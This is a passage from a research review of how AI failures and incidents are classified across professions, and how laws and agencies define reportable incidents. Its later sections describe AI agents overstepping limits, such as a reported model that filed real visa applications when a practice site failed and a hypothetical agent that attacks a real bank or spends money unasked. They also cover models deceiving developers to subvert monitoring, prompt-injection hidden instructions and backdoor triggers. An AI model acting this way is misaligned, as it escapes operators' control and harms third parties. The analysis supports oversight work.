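Computer security has a much longer record of testing a shared classification. Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an evaluator answers eight questions about a software flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10. Companies use the score to decide which flaws to repair first. According to the official specification, the score should not depend on who assigns it or where they work.

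People often classify the same failure differently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) each scored four common flaws. One was a fault in Adobe Acrobat that an attacker could exploit with a malicious PDF. About 60 per cent called the attack local, because the faulty program runs on the victim's computer, and 40 per cent called it a network attack, because the file usually arrives by email. On "scope", which concerns whether a flaw affects other components, participants split about 60 to 40 on every flaw. One participant compared asking people for their opinion to tossing coins.

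Participants' accuracy improved with knowledge of the documented CVSS rules but not with years of experience using CVSS. About 30 per cent had never read the documentation. Nine months later, 59 participants scored the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of them gave different severity ratings. If individuals are this inconsistent, some of the disagreement between professions in any study will be noise.

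One participant admitted picking an arbitrary answer to lower the score to a level that seemed right. Any category that triggers an obligation carries this risk, because someone who has already decided that a failure isn't serious can choose a label to match.

Yet in the same survey, 80 per cent of participants found CVSS useful, even though 85 per cent found it inconsistent. Wunder and colleagues also report that about ten evaluators usually take part in an assessment, and that colleagues always or often review the scores of 55 per cent of participants. CVSS may be useful partly because it gives these people specific questions to argue about. But most of the benefit could come from the discussions themselves, in which case a company that adopted the scores without the reviews would benefit much less.

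Organisations also disagree, as individuals do. The US National Vulnerability Database scores flaws that software makers, researchers and other bodies have often already scored. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared both sides' scores for 44,180 flaws. For 194 of 266 issuing bodies, or 73 per cent, the median record differed from the national database on at least one of the eight answers. Some bodies had given different scores to flaws they described in identical words.

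The type of organisation affects how often its scores differ from those of other organisations, and in which direction. Zhang and colleagues discussed the differences with the national database and several issuing bodies, and concluded that some were human error and others were justified. They found improvement since 2025. They also warn that a program trained on one organisation's scores may learn that organisation's appetite for risk, and that its accuracy can fall by 40 per cent when it is applied to another source. An AI classifier trained on one company's incident labels is likely to have a similar problem.

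Low agreement can be harmless if two scales measure different things. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with other systems for ranking flaws, including one that predicts whether attackers will exploit them, and found kappas close to zero. Attackers may never exploit a severe flaw, so both scores could be right. Problems can arise if a manager treats the two scores as interchangeable.

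### What aviation learned from accident codes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) when discussing how formal reporting can reveal the causes of accidents. HFACS sorts causes into 19 categories on four levels, from a pilot's unsafe acts up to the organisation's influence. Its reliability has been disputed for years.

*Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Agreement was higher when coders had more training and kept closer to the original categories. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), 125 safety professionals who had just attended a two-day workshop classified 95 causes from real industrial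 accidents, five for each category. Their classifications were reliable, both between people and when the same people repeated the task two weeks later. But the researchers had already extracted the causes. An investigator has to find them in a messy account first, and two investigators may not find the same ones.

Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, accused the review of misrepresenting three studies of a US Defense Department version that used about 150 finer-grained codes, called nanocodes. Overall agreement looked acceptable, but mainly because of "high reliability in rejecting nanocodes that clearly did not apply". For example, coders can score well by agreeing that the pilot's eyesight had nothing to do with an engine fire, even if they disagree about what caused it. According to Burnham, the Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because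 the system was unreliable.

Scott Shappell, who co-wrote the review, replied that the detailed codes are not part of HFACS. He said that organisations write their own to suit their needs, and that the Air Force should have cut the number of codes instead of abandoning the framework. Burnham is right that an average over many irrelevant codes is uninformative, and a long AI taxonomy could make agreement look better than it is in the same way. Shappell's distinction is also reasonable, and resembles Star and Griesemer's between broad categories that many organisations share and detailed ones that each adapts. This dispute suggests that people who agree on the broad categories may still disagree on the detailed ones, even within one organisation.

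Only one of the aviation studies compared professions. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, had air traffic controllers and human factors specialists classify military air traffic control incidents, and found low consensus. Controllers bring knowledge of the work and specialists bring the theory of error, much as engineers bring knowledge of a model and policy staff bring knowledge of the rules. Olsen tested them in a small organisation under realistic conditions, so the low consensus is a reason for caution about results from workshops.

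### An experiment with both professions

None of these studies had policy staff and engineers classify the same AI failures. High agreement among engineers shows that a definition and some training are enough to make them consistent, but lawyers given the same definition might agree just as closely with each other while choosing different labels from the engineers. Low agreement between the professions would not show that a taxonomy fails as a boundary object, since a boundary object can work without consensus. An experiment would also have to test what each group can do with the other's labels.

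The study could start with 40 policy staff and 40 engineers from several companies, leaving out anyone who has done both jobs. The researchers would choose 40 incidents whose causes and consequences investigators had later established, including a few near misses and some harms without a technical fault. Experts in a preliminary CVSS study felt worn out after ten cases, so each participant would classify only eight, which would still give every incident eight labels from each profession. Participants would work from the same reports and definitions, without conferring. They would classify their eight incidents again some months later to show how often people change their own answers. The researchers would report agreement separately for each category to avoid the problem Burnham identified.

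In the next stage, each participant would make decisions about six incidents they had not seen. An engineer would choose which component to inspect first and write a test for the fault. A policy officer would decide whether to notify an authority and whether to change a rule. Everyone would get a short account of each incident. For two incidents, they would also get a label and its definition, chosen by someone in the other profession. For another two, they would instead get a note of similar length, written by that same person in ordinary language without using the taxonomy. For the last two, they would get only the account. This makes 80 decisions of each kind per profession.

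Judges would score the decisions knowing the investigators' findings but not what each participant had received. The engineers' choices are easier to score because the cause is known. For policy decisions, the judges could compare participants' choices with those a separate panel of policy staff made with the full findings. The comparison with the ordinary note is important because, if the note helps as much as the label, the colleague's explanation is useful but the taxonomy adds nothing.

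| Agreement within each profession | Agreement between professions | Decisions with labels, compared with notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Better | The categories have a common meaning, perhaps because someone imposed it |
| High | Low | Better | The taxonomy works as a boundary object despite different meanings |
| High | Low | No better | The professions share words but sort failures by their own lists |
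| Low | Low | No better | The categories are too vague for either profession |

The participants could then meet, revise the definitions and repeat the exercise with new incidents. If the engineers' tests changed the policy staff's categories, or the reverse, that would be evidence of the back-and-forth movement Star described. The researchers should publish their predictions beforehand.

The main weakness of such an experiment is that the labels have no consequences for the participants. In a company, people may resist a label they understand because of what it would oblige them to do. A company could reduce this problem by running the test on its own new incidents, where the labels do have consequences, but it would have fewer participants and might not want to publish the results.

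## What practitioners say about translation between policy and engineering

Policy staff and engineers have to classify failures together as part of their jobs. Researchers have interviewed or consulted about 200 people who do this or similar work. These people described what colleagues misunderstood, who resolved the misunderstandings and who bore the consequences.

### Whom researchers have interviewed

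Three of the most useful studies date from before 2025, when AI products were much less capable, so they are best read as history. Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed data scientists and software engineers for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked specialists in the social and ethical risks of AI how they assess those risks and whether methods from safety engineering would help. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied people who had worked with other professions to make AI systems fairer in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*.

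*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) studies developers who build software on other people's models. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with red teamers in China, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with people who make the sets of hostile prompts that red teams use. Mengesha and colleagues also consulted risk professionals before designing their method for counting incidents.

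| Study | People | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | 45 people in 28 organisations | Interviews | Teams struggled most over requirements, training data and fitting the model into the product |
| Rismani and colleagues | 30 risk specialists in six companies | Interviews, with a short introduction to two safety methods | Risk assessment was inconsistent, and company incentives worked against it |
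| Deng and colleagues | 23 people in 17 companies | 17 interviews and five workshops | A few motivated individuals bridged the professions, with little recognition |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 developers, and 86 in a survey | Interviews, survey and a comparison with 874 incidents | Developers knew about the risks but lacked concrete guidance |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 red teamers and people in related jobs | Interviews | Employers' priorities limited what red teams looked for |
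| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 makers and evaluators of red-teaming datasets | Interviews | Professional background affected what people took red teaming to be |
| Mengesha and colleagues | 42 risk and safety professionals, and 44 in a survey | 31 video interviews, 11 written replies and a survey | Professions had no common way to describe types of incident |

None of these researchers followed a policy team and an engineering team that shared a failure taxonomy, and several studies included few or no people from one side. Only two of the 30 people in Rismani and colleagues' study were engineers, while Gao and colleagues interviewed only developers. Mengesha and colleagues consulted five people in government and one in the technology sector. Nahar and colleagues tried to speak to several people in each organisation, but in some they reached only one person and so heard only one side.

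The volunteers are also unlikely to be typical. Gao and colleagues wrote to 667 users of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 13 gave interviews. They found five more people through their own contacts, then discarded two interviews that yielded nothing useful. Many of the people Deng and colleagues recruited dropped out before the sessions, possibly because fairness is a sensitive topic. Those who stayed probably cared about fairness more than their colleagues did, since engineers who see no value in a subject rarely volunteer to discuss it.

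Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models, are especially hard to study. Rismani and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, may have come closest. They studied six companies, including four large multinationals, but don't name them, and confidentiality limited what some interviewees could disclose. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) all worked at Microsoft, but their essay, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, uses no internal information or original fieldwork. They write that outside researchers have little opportunity to study commercial red teams, and that non-disclosure agreements may stop employees from raising concerns in public. There seems to be no interview study of how policy and engineering staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind decide what to call a failure. Microsoft's red team has published its own vocabulary, but only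 as one team's description of its own work.

### Different words and different meanings

Carlile's simplest boundary, where people use different words for the same thing, should be the easiest to cross. In Deng and colleagues' study, technical staff tended to judge a model by its outputs, while product staff thought about what customers would notice. One user-experience specialist held joint sessions in which colleagues described how they evaluated fairness and sketched the connections between their methods. People then began to use similar terms, but only, the specialist said, because they "finally understood each other's goals". If that is typical, a common vocabulary comes partly from working together, and a glossary handed out beforehand will achieve less than its writers hope.

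Glossaries can still help when they are specific. A data scientist in the same study wrote one with user researchers at a company that provides AI services for healthcare. They used situations from the company's services to explain measures such as equalized odds, which requires a system to make each kind of error equally often for different groups of people.

A product manager told Rismani and colleagues that sociologists start from harm and engineers from failure. It would be wrong to define the two words as synonyms in a glossary, since harm and failure can each occur without the other.

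Failure mode and effects analysis, one of the safety methods that Rismani and colleagues showed their interviewees, separates a failure's effect from its cause. A team lists what a system has to do, how each function could fail, what the effect would be, what might cause it and which controls would detect it. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiplies the scores to decide what to repair first. For Air Canada's chatbot, the function would be to state the refund rules, and the failure would be to state a rule the airline does not have. The effect would be that a passenger pays too much, and the cause might be a script that nobody updated. A policy officer could fill in the effect and an engineer the cause without first agreeing on which is the real problem.

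The interviewees liked this structure, but they had heard only a five-minute introduction, which used a car tyre as its example, and had ten minutes to discuss it. They pointed out that the method does not prompt anyone to think about how people interact with an AI system. The scores could also cause trouble. One researcher said that nobody knows whether some social risks are 10 or 90 per cent likely.

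Words with several meanings, such as "red teaming", cause subtler problems because people may not notice that they mean different things. Staff at outsourcing firms told Ren and colleagues that red teaming means posing as a malicious hacker to find security flaws. An in-house red teamer described testing how both the system and its users react, and a risk expert compared the job to content moderation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that some people treat red teaming as exploration and others treat it as classification. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise reports that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment of the work. A policy officer who requires a chatbot to "pass red teaming" might therefore receive a competent security test that doesn't cover refunds.

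Alvarado Garcia and colleagues find that four well-known prompt datasets each define harm differently, which adds to the confusion. In AdvBench, a set of 500 hostile text strings, a response is harmful if it violates the model's safety constraints. HH-RLHF uses people's judgments of which answers are harmful, and HarmBench uses a standard taxonomy with categories such as violence and self-harm. Two teams could therefore both report that 2 per cent of a model's answers were harmful while counting quite different answers.

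"Safety" has a similar range of meanings. When Gao and colleagues asked developers about it, one thought of answers that break local laws or offend people. Another listed stolen data, racist output, hallucination and serious bugs in code copied from a model, while a third mostly meant privacy and factual accuracy. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers turn the abstract word into concrete failures in their own products. The answers support this, but the interviewers redirected developers who brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence, so we can't tell from the study how often developers think of safety in those broader terms.

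Even people who study incidents have to combine sources that define "incident" differently. Mengesha and colleagues used both Verizon's annual data breach reports and the AI Incident Database. Verizon defines an incident as a security event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. It would count a theft of bank records by ordinary hackers, but the AI Incident Database would not. The database could include a chatbot's wrong answer about refunds, which falls outside Verizon's definition.

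### When everyone understands and somebody has to pay

Clearer definitions do little for people who already understand each other but want different things. One outsourced red teamer told Ren and colleagues about generating false reports of a weather disaster, with entertaining details to make them engaging. The leadership first thought the material could promote the product on social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to halt its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," the red teamer said, meaning the defenders. Presumably everyone knew what misinformation was, but the leadership objected to the red team's success.

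At the companies in Rismani and colleagues' study, the people who identified a risk often worked outside the team that would have to reduce it. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products and research teams for publishing papers, so both had reasons to see a risk assessment as a delay. Some repairs would take months or years. Where ethics review was optional, a team could avoid an unwelcome label by never asking for a review. One programme manager described teams that had to decide for themselves what was "fair enough", and wondered who would be liable if the decision was wrong.

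People who agree that a risk exists can still disagree about how to deal with it. Engineers in the study tended to suggest new training data, adjustments to the model or filters. Ethicists, social scientists and designers preferred changes to the product's interface, clearer explanations for users or a new policy. One computer scientist acknowledged that some problems have no algorithmic solution and deferred to other professions on those. Each proposal gives the work to a different team, so the choice is partly about which team's schedule will be disrupted.

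One data scientist in Deng and colleagues' study worked at a company that had repeatedly rejected a checklist on racial bias in its products, but already required every product team to complete a privacy assessment before launch. The data scientist and a colleague teamed up with the privacy team and added fairness questions to that assessment. Nobody had to persuade product teams to fill it in, and people from other teams began asking to work on fairness. But the data scientist doubted that this arrangement would last, and wanted the company to examine where privacy and fairness conflict instead of hiding fairness inside privacy.

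This worked because product teams could not launch without the form. The fairness questions were closer to an imposed standard than to a boundary object, at least for teams that filled them in only to get their product approved. A product manager in the same study applied milder pressure by scoring models from 1 to 10 and giving low scores to those with no fairness analysis. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager explained. Another product manager, who also used numbers to persuade data scientists, admitted that the numbers left out much of what fairness means, so a score can get engineers to work on a category without helping them understand it.

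### The people in between

Companies seldom hire anyone specifically to translate between professions. In Deng and colleagues' study, product managers, designers and data scientists did this on top of their own jobs. Technical staff had complained that published guidelines were too abstract to help them choose a measure. One product manager annotated the company's fairness guidelines with examples and questions about a sentiment-analysis product. A designer wrote modules showing what each guideline would mean in an actual product, and two data scientists from other companies said such modules would be extremely valuable.

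Lawyers could also do this translation. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (2024) recommends using boundary objects to communicate between lawyers and technical staff, and gives an example from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation worked with researchers on plain-language graphics that compared its current trademark policy with a proposed one. Volunteers could see what each policy would allow them to do and comment before the foundation made the change. The example doesn't involve AI failures, but it is unusual in giving the people affected by a rule a usable version of it while they could still influence the wording.

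Without an intermediary, people may discuss terms without getting to what they mean in practice. The specialist who ran the joint sessions said that conversations about fairness "stayed at a superficial level and went nowhere" when colleagues did not connect their own idea of it to what it meant for users. Ren and colleagues describe a Chinese social media company where four people oversaw an AI system that writes comments under users' posts. Each monitored a different set of keywords, and their discussions never went beyond the list. The categories were detailed enough to use, but the team had no broader goal to discuss, so a harmful comment that contained none of the keywords could easily pass.

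Translating between policy and engineering is tiring and mostly unrewarded. An engineer at a small company got the same questions about fairness so often that they wrote a crash course for colleagues in their spare time. The company made it standard material for new employees, but keeping it up to date sometimes took several major revisions in a week. Most organisations did not count such work in annual reviews. A research scientist complained that engineers walked out of meetings and left others to turn the discussion into principles. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), a study of the semiconductor industry, also finds that extra responsibility for communication can add to people's mental load and take effort away from their main tasks.

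These accounts suggest that a shared list often works only because somebody keeps explaining it. The crash course is a partial exception, since new employees could use it without its author present, though the author still had to revise it. The sample may make individuals seem more important than they are, because Deng and colleagues deliberately recruited people who had worked across professions on fairness. The engineers who walked out of the meetings might have given a different explanation, such as the lack of an agenda.

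### Restating general harms in local terms

Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that explaining a general list of harms is not enough. They borrow the term "vernacularization" from Sally Engle Merry, an anthropologist who found that communities adopt human rights by reworking general principles in terms that make sense locally. Kennedy and Vargas Campos contrast this with translation, in which specialists match the terms of one system to those of another and the community only receives the result.

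Their example is education, and they begin with four ways in which schools differ from the rest of society. Pupils need privacy to make mistakes in front of others, but also accept more supervision than most adults would. Teachers have authority over how people learn. Learning depends on relationships, and its purpose is to change people as well as inform them. They then take the general category "misinformation harms", which covers false or misleading information that gives people false beliefs, and ask what it would mean in a place with these values.

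The result is a new category, "Accuracy, Authenticity and Treatment Harms", for material that looks correct to a learner but is wrong or reflects reasoning that experts have rejected. Kennedy and Vargas Campos trace its consequences at three levels. At the level of system capabilities, a pupil may do badly in a test because an AI tutor taught the wrong facts or marked answers wrongly. At the level of human interaction, the pupil falls behind and may lose trust in the teacher. At the level of society, people may leave school badly prepared for work. Teachers already watch for falling marks, so the local version gives them a familiar sign that an AI system may be failing.

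It also identifies who is likely to be blamed. Parents may hold the teacher responsible for a failure that began in the software. Kennedy and Vargas Campos call teachers and pupils in this position "moral crumple zones", a term from accident research for people who take the blame when a system fails. A general list that records only misinformation would leave this out, and an engineer who had never worked in a school might miss it too.

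The argument is plausible, but the example does not test it. Kennedy and Vargas Campos say that communities themselves must drive the process, yet they derived their education categories from academic literature and offer them as one plausible result. They do not report that teachers used the categories to prevent anything. They also concede that the process takes time and money, and that communities harmed by earlier research may not want to take part. By their definition, the product manager who annotated the company's guidelines was closer to translating than to vernacularizing, because the people affected by the product did not write the notes.

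Many engineers might be content to have policy translated for them. Gao and colleagues identified insufficient guidance from policy and regulation as the main challenge, and they recommend a checklist that researchers and policymakers would write for developers. A small software company with no ethics staff may find a concrete list from outside much more useful than an invitation to develop its own. The people best placed to adapt a taxonomy often have the least time to do it, which is a serious problem for the argument for local adaptation, especially in schools.

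### The case for one vocabulary

Others see local variety as the problem. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends standard taxonomies that classify incidents and harms by sector, severity, root cause and effect on the United Nations' development goals, so that countries and industries could compare their records and spot trends. It cites a database entry about the ethics of academic authors and how journals screen papers, which does not meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident. Agarwal and Nene add that common categories would let regulators decide which harms to tackle first and apply lessons from one sector or region to another.

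Some practitioners want shared categories for AI failures. Compliance staff in finance told Mengesha and colleagues that they rely on informally shared news links because classification isn't consistent across organisations. Consultants and auditors hoped for standard categories linked to established frameworks such as NIST's. These practitioners have to compare companies or justify spending on safety, and a category that only one company understands is of little use to them.

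The consultations also show how hard it would be to write a single list. Mengesha and colleagues found that people thought about harm differently depending on their jobs, with industry staff thinking in terms of controls and compliance, researchers in terms of experiments and capability tests, and policy staff in terms of advocacy and regulation. People who modelled threats or tested systems before release had little direct use for incident trends, because their decisions depended on what a model could do and when the company planned to launch it. Almost everyone in the survey wanted better incident statistics, but Mengesha and colleagues were asking about a method they had proposed, which may have encouraged polite answers.

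They solved this by standardising the question and leaving the categories open. An analyst specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to that risk, which harmful event to count and over what period. A consumer regulator could ask how many passengers who consult airline chatbots about refunds lose money each year by relying on a false answer. An engineer could ask how many of one chatbot's answers about refunds contradict the fare rules each month. Both questions have the same structure, so each person can see exactly what the other is counting, but they can't add the two totals.

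Advocates of local and common vocabularies disagree less than they seem to. Kennedy and Vargas Campos accept that general taxonomies have important uses in law and policy, and their table keeps "misinformation harms" beside the version for schools. A ministry could count incidents under the general heading while schools act on the local one. This becomes difficult when a local category includes incidents that don't fit its general heading. For example, an AI system's errors in marking pupils' answers belong to the new education category, but a regulator might well count them as discrimination if the system marks some groups more harshly. Someone who knows both lists then has to decide where the incident goes and record the decision so that others classify similar incidents the same way.

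A common vocabulary therefore makes most sense for counting and comparing failures, and a local one for deciding what to repair. The interviews provide little evidence that a standard list would remove the need for intermediaries. They don't support dropping the list either, since the people who annotated guidelines and wrote modules needed a list to work from.

### No direct test so far

No published study seems to have tested an AI failure taxonomy as a boundary object. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists a more basic question as unsolved: how to check whether the emerging definitions of an incident are useful and have their intended effect.

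The nearest work concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) observes that the same AI system can be something for engineers to build, lawyers to assess and managers to run. A legal requirement can be a specification to one person, an obligation to another and a benchmark to a third. The paper treats both the system and the requirements as boundary objects. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) takes the same view and builds on Lee's work on groups that have not yet settled what they share. It proposes an artefact to help such groups negotiate meanings until the boundary objects become stable. A failure taxonomy could serve this purpose in a sandbox, but neither paper uses a taxonomy as the shared object.

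Of the interview studies, Rismani and colleagues offer the most relevant evidence on whether people can cooperate before they agree on meanings, and they use Star's term "interpretive flexibility". Their interviewees did not share a definition of social or ethical risk. Some meant harm to users or society, others a breach of the company's published AI principles, and a smaller number a violation of human rights. The interviewees assessed products anyway, and many valued the flexibility because a strict definition might miss the harms of a new technology. But they also said productive conversation requires clear definitions, and that the work was slow and frustrating without a common language.

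## How laws and agencies define a reportable AI incident

Legislatures that fine companies for failing to report an incident need a more precise definition than people inside a company, who can assess risks for years without agreeing on what "harm" means. The European Union's AI Act has one definition of a reportable incident, and California, New York and Illinois share another for the most powerful models. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US federal agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), adds a voluntary one. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the guidance isn't limited to machines that surpass people.

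### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which is any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
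- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause, in a single incident, death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

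These thresholds produce odd results. If a model escapes its developer's control and breaks a technician's arm, the developer has to report it. If the same model destroys $900 million worth of property but hurts nobody, the developer probably doesn't have to report it, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. A foreign government could also copy a model's weights without the developer having to report it, if nobody was hurt.

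The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) list the same four events in almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a common template for state laws. Before New York reached this template through political bargaining, its bill also covered some events that merely showed an increased risk of critical harm, according to Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the governor threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, and that the compromise replaced much of the original.

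*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, notes that New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

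When the reporting clock starts matters because engineers hold the facts and policy staff choose the category. Suppose an engineer finds logs at nine on Monday morning that would justify a reasonable belief that a reportable incident occurred, but policy staff don't decide that the event qualifies until Friday. The Illinois deadline would have passed at nine on Thursday morning, while in California the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on Friday. The Illinois wording therefore gives the two teams a much stronger reason to talk as soon as the engineer finds the logs.

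None of these deadlines limits how long a company may take to notice a problem. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October, so most of the delay came before such a deadline would begin.

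The reports can be very short. The states' reporting forms have to collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened, and record whether it involved internal use of the model. The laws don't require companies to give a cause, a software version or any logs. A complete report could therefore explain why the event qualifies in more detail than it explains the fault.

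### The European definition

The AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. It covers far more than the American state laws do, since a single death is enough and a rights violation need not injure anyone. DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism that many of the terms are undefined or vague.

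Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report an incident once they establish a causal link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. According to Latham & Watkins, the limit is ten days if the system may have caused a death and two days for a widespread infringement. The two-day limit also applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

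The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems proposes simpler reporting in sectors with their own equivalent rules. Companies there would report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act and everything else under the sector's rules. The choice of category would then determine which authority receives the report.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the Commission has issued non-binding guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Act's definition lists harms to people, rights, infrastructure, property and the environment, but a model's developer may first see a security breach with no known victim. A company that relies on the Act's wording instead of the guidance might not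 report such a breach.

### The texts compared

The table adds the OECD's definitions, which countries can adopt but which create no duty to report.

| | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | OECD | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts? | A frontier model, or someone who gains access to its weights | An AI system | An AI system | One or more AI agents |
| Which event counts? | Injury after weight theft or loss of control, a catastrophe, or deception of the developer | An incident or malfunction that leads to harm | Development, use or malfunction that leads to harm | Uninstructed action that compromises the operator's policies or controls |
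| How much harm? | For a catastrophe, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage; one injury for weight theft or loss of control; none for deception | A death, a rights violation, or serious harm of another listed kind | Any harm of the listed kinds | None, but the action must be significant |
| Does testing count? | Yes, except for deception in a test designed to elicit it | The definition doesn't mention it | Yes, if development leads to harm | Yes |
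| Do near misses count? | Not as such, though deception needs no actual harm | No | Yes, as hazards | Yes, in a separate category |
| Deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Up to 15 days for high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for general-purpose models | None | Reporting is voluntary |

Only the OECD's definition clearly covers a loss as small as Moffatt's.

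### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

Under the federal guidance, a "control incident" occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or ensure human oversight. Such an incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

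Security teams already had a definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the guidance quotes from federal law. It covers events that, without lawful authority, jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, as well as violations of security or acceptable-use policies. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish this from a control incident, which has an AI as its source. A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which can be any computer system or the information on it.

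Earlier federal work more often treated the AI as the target. SecurityWeek describes a CISA exercise about incidents that jeopardise an AI system or connected systems and information. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a NIST scientist's slides from May 2026, lists victim, target and "deceiver" serving an attacker or defender among the AI's possible roles. The October guidance focuses on agents that cross a boundary with no attacker involved.

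Suppose a company tells an agent to look for security flaws in a practice copy of a bank's website. The table shows how the two definitions would apply to several possible outcomes.

| What happens | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the practice copy | No, because the operator told it to | No, because the company authorised it |
| The copy fails to load, so the agent breaks into the real bank | Yes | Yes, at the bank |
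| Hidden instructions on a web page lead the agent to attack the bank | No, because an adversary directed it | Yes, at the bank |
| The agent spends the company's money on extra computing power without permission | Yes, if the spending is significant | Perhaps, if it violates an acceptable-use policy |
| The agent tries to reach the real bank, but a network control blocks it | Probably a near miss, unless the attempt itself compromised a policy | Perhaps, if the bank was in imminent danger |

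Hoefer describes a milder version of the second outcome. One of Anthropic's models could not load a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real one on a State Department website and filed incomplete visa applications.

A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This is broader than the usual meaning of a near miss, because the control incident that was avoided might itself have been harmless. The AI Incident Database's editors would usually exclude the agent's blocked attempt on the bank because the safeguard worked. A company using the federal definition could record the attempt and ask why the agent made it.

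The guidance counts an action as "instructed" if either the operator or an adversary directed it. An adversary could do this by hiding instructions in text the agent reads or by training a secret trigger, called a backdoor, into the model. Hoefer explains the exclusion by distinguishing events where somebody is trying to make the system misbehave from those where nobody told it to act, even if both produce similar headlines.

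Attacks with hidden instructions and uninstructed actions also need different repairs. Engineers have to restrict what the agent will accept as a command after an attack, while after an uninstructed action they need to examine the agent's training, the wording of its task and the access it had. A count that mixed the two might rise because attackers had become more active, even if agents had not become harder to control.

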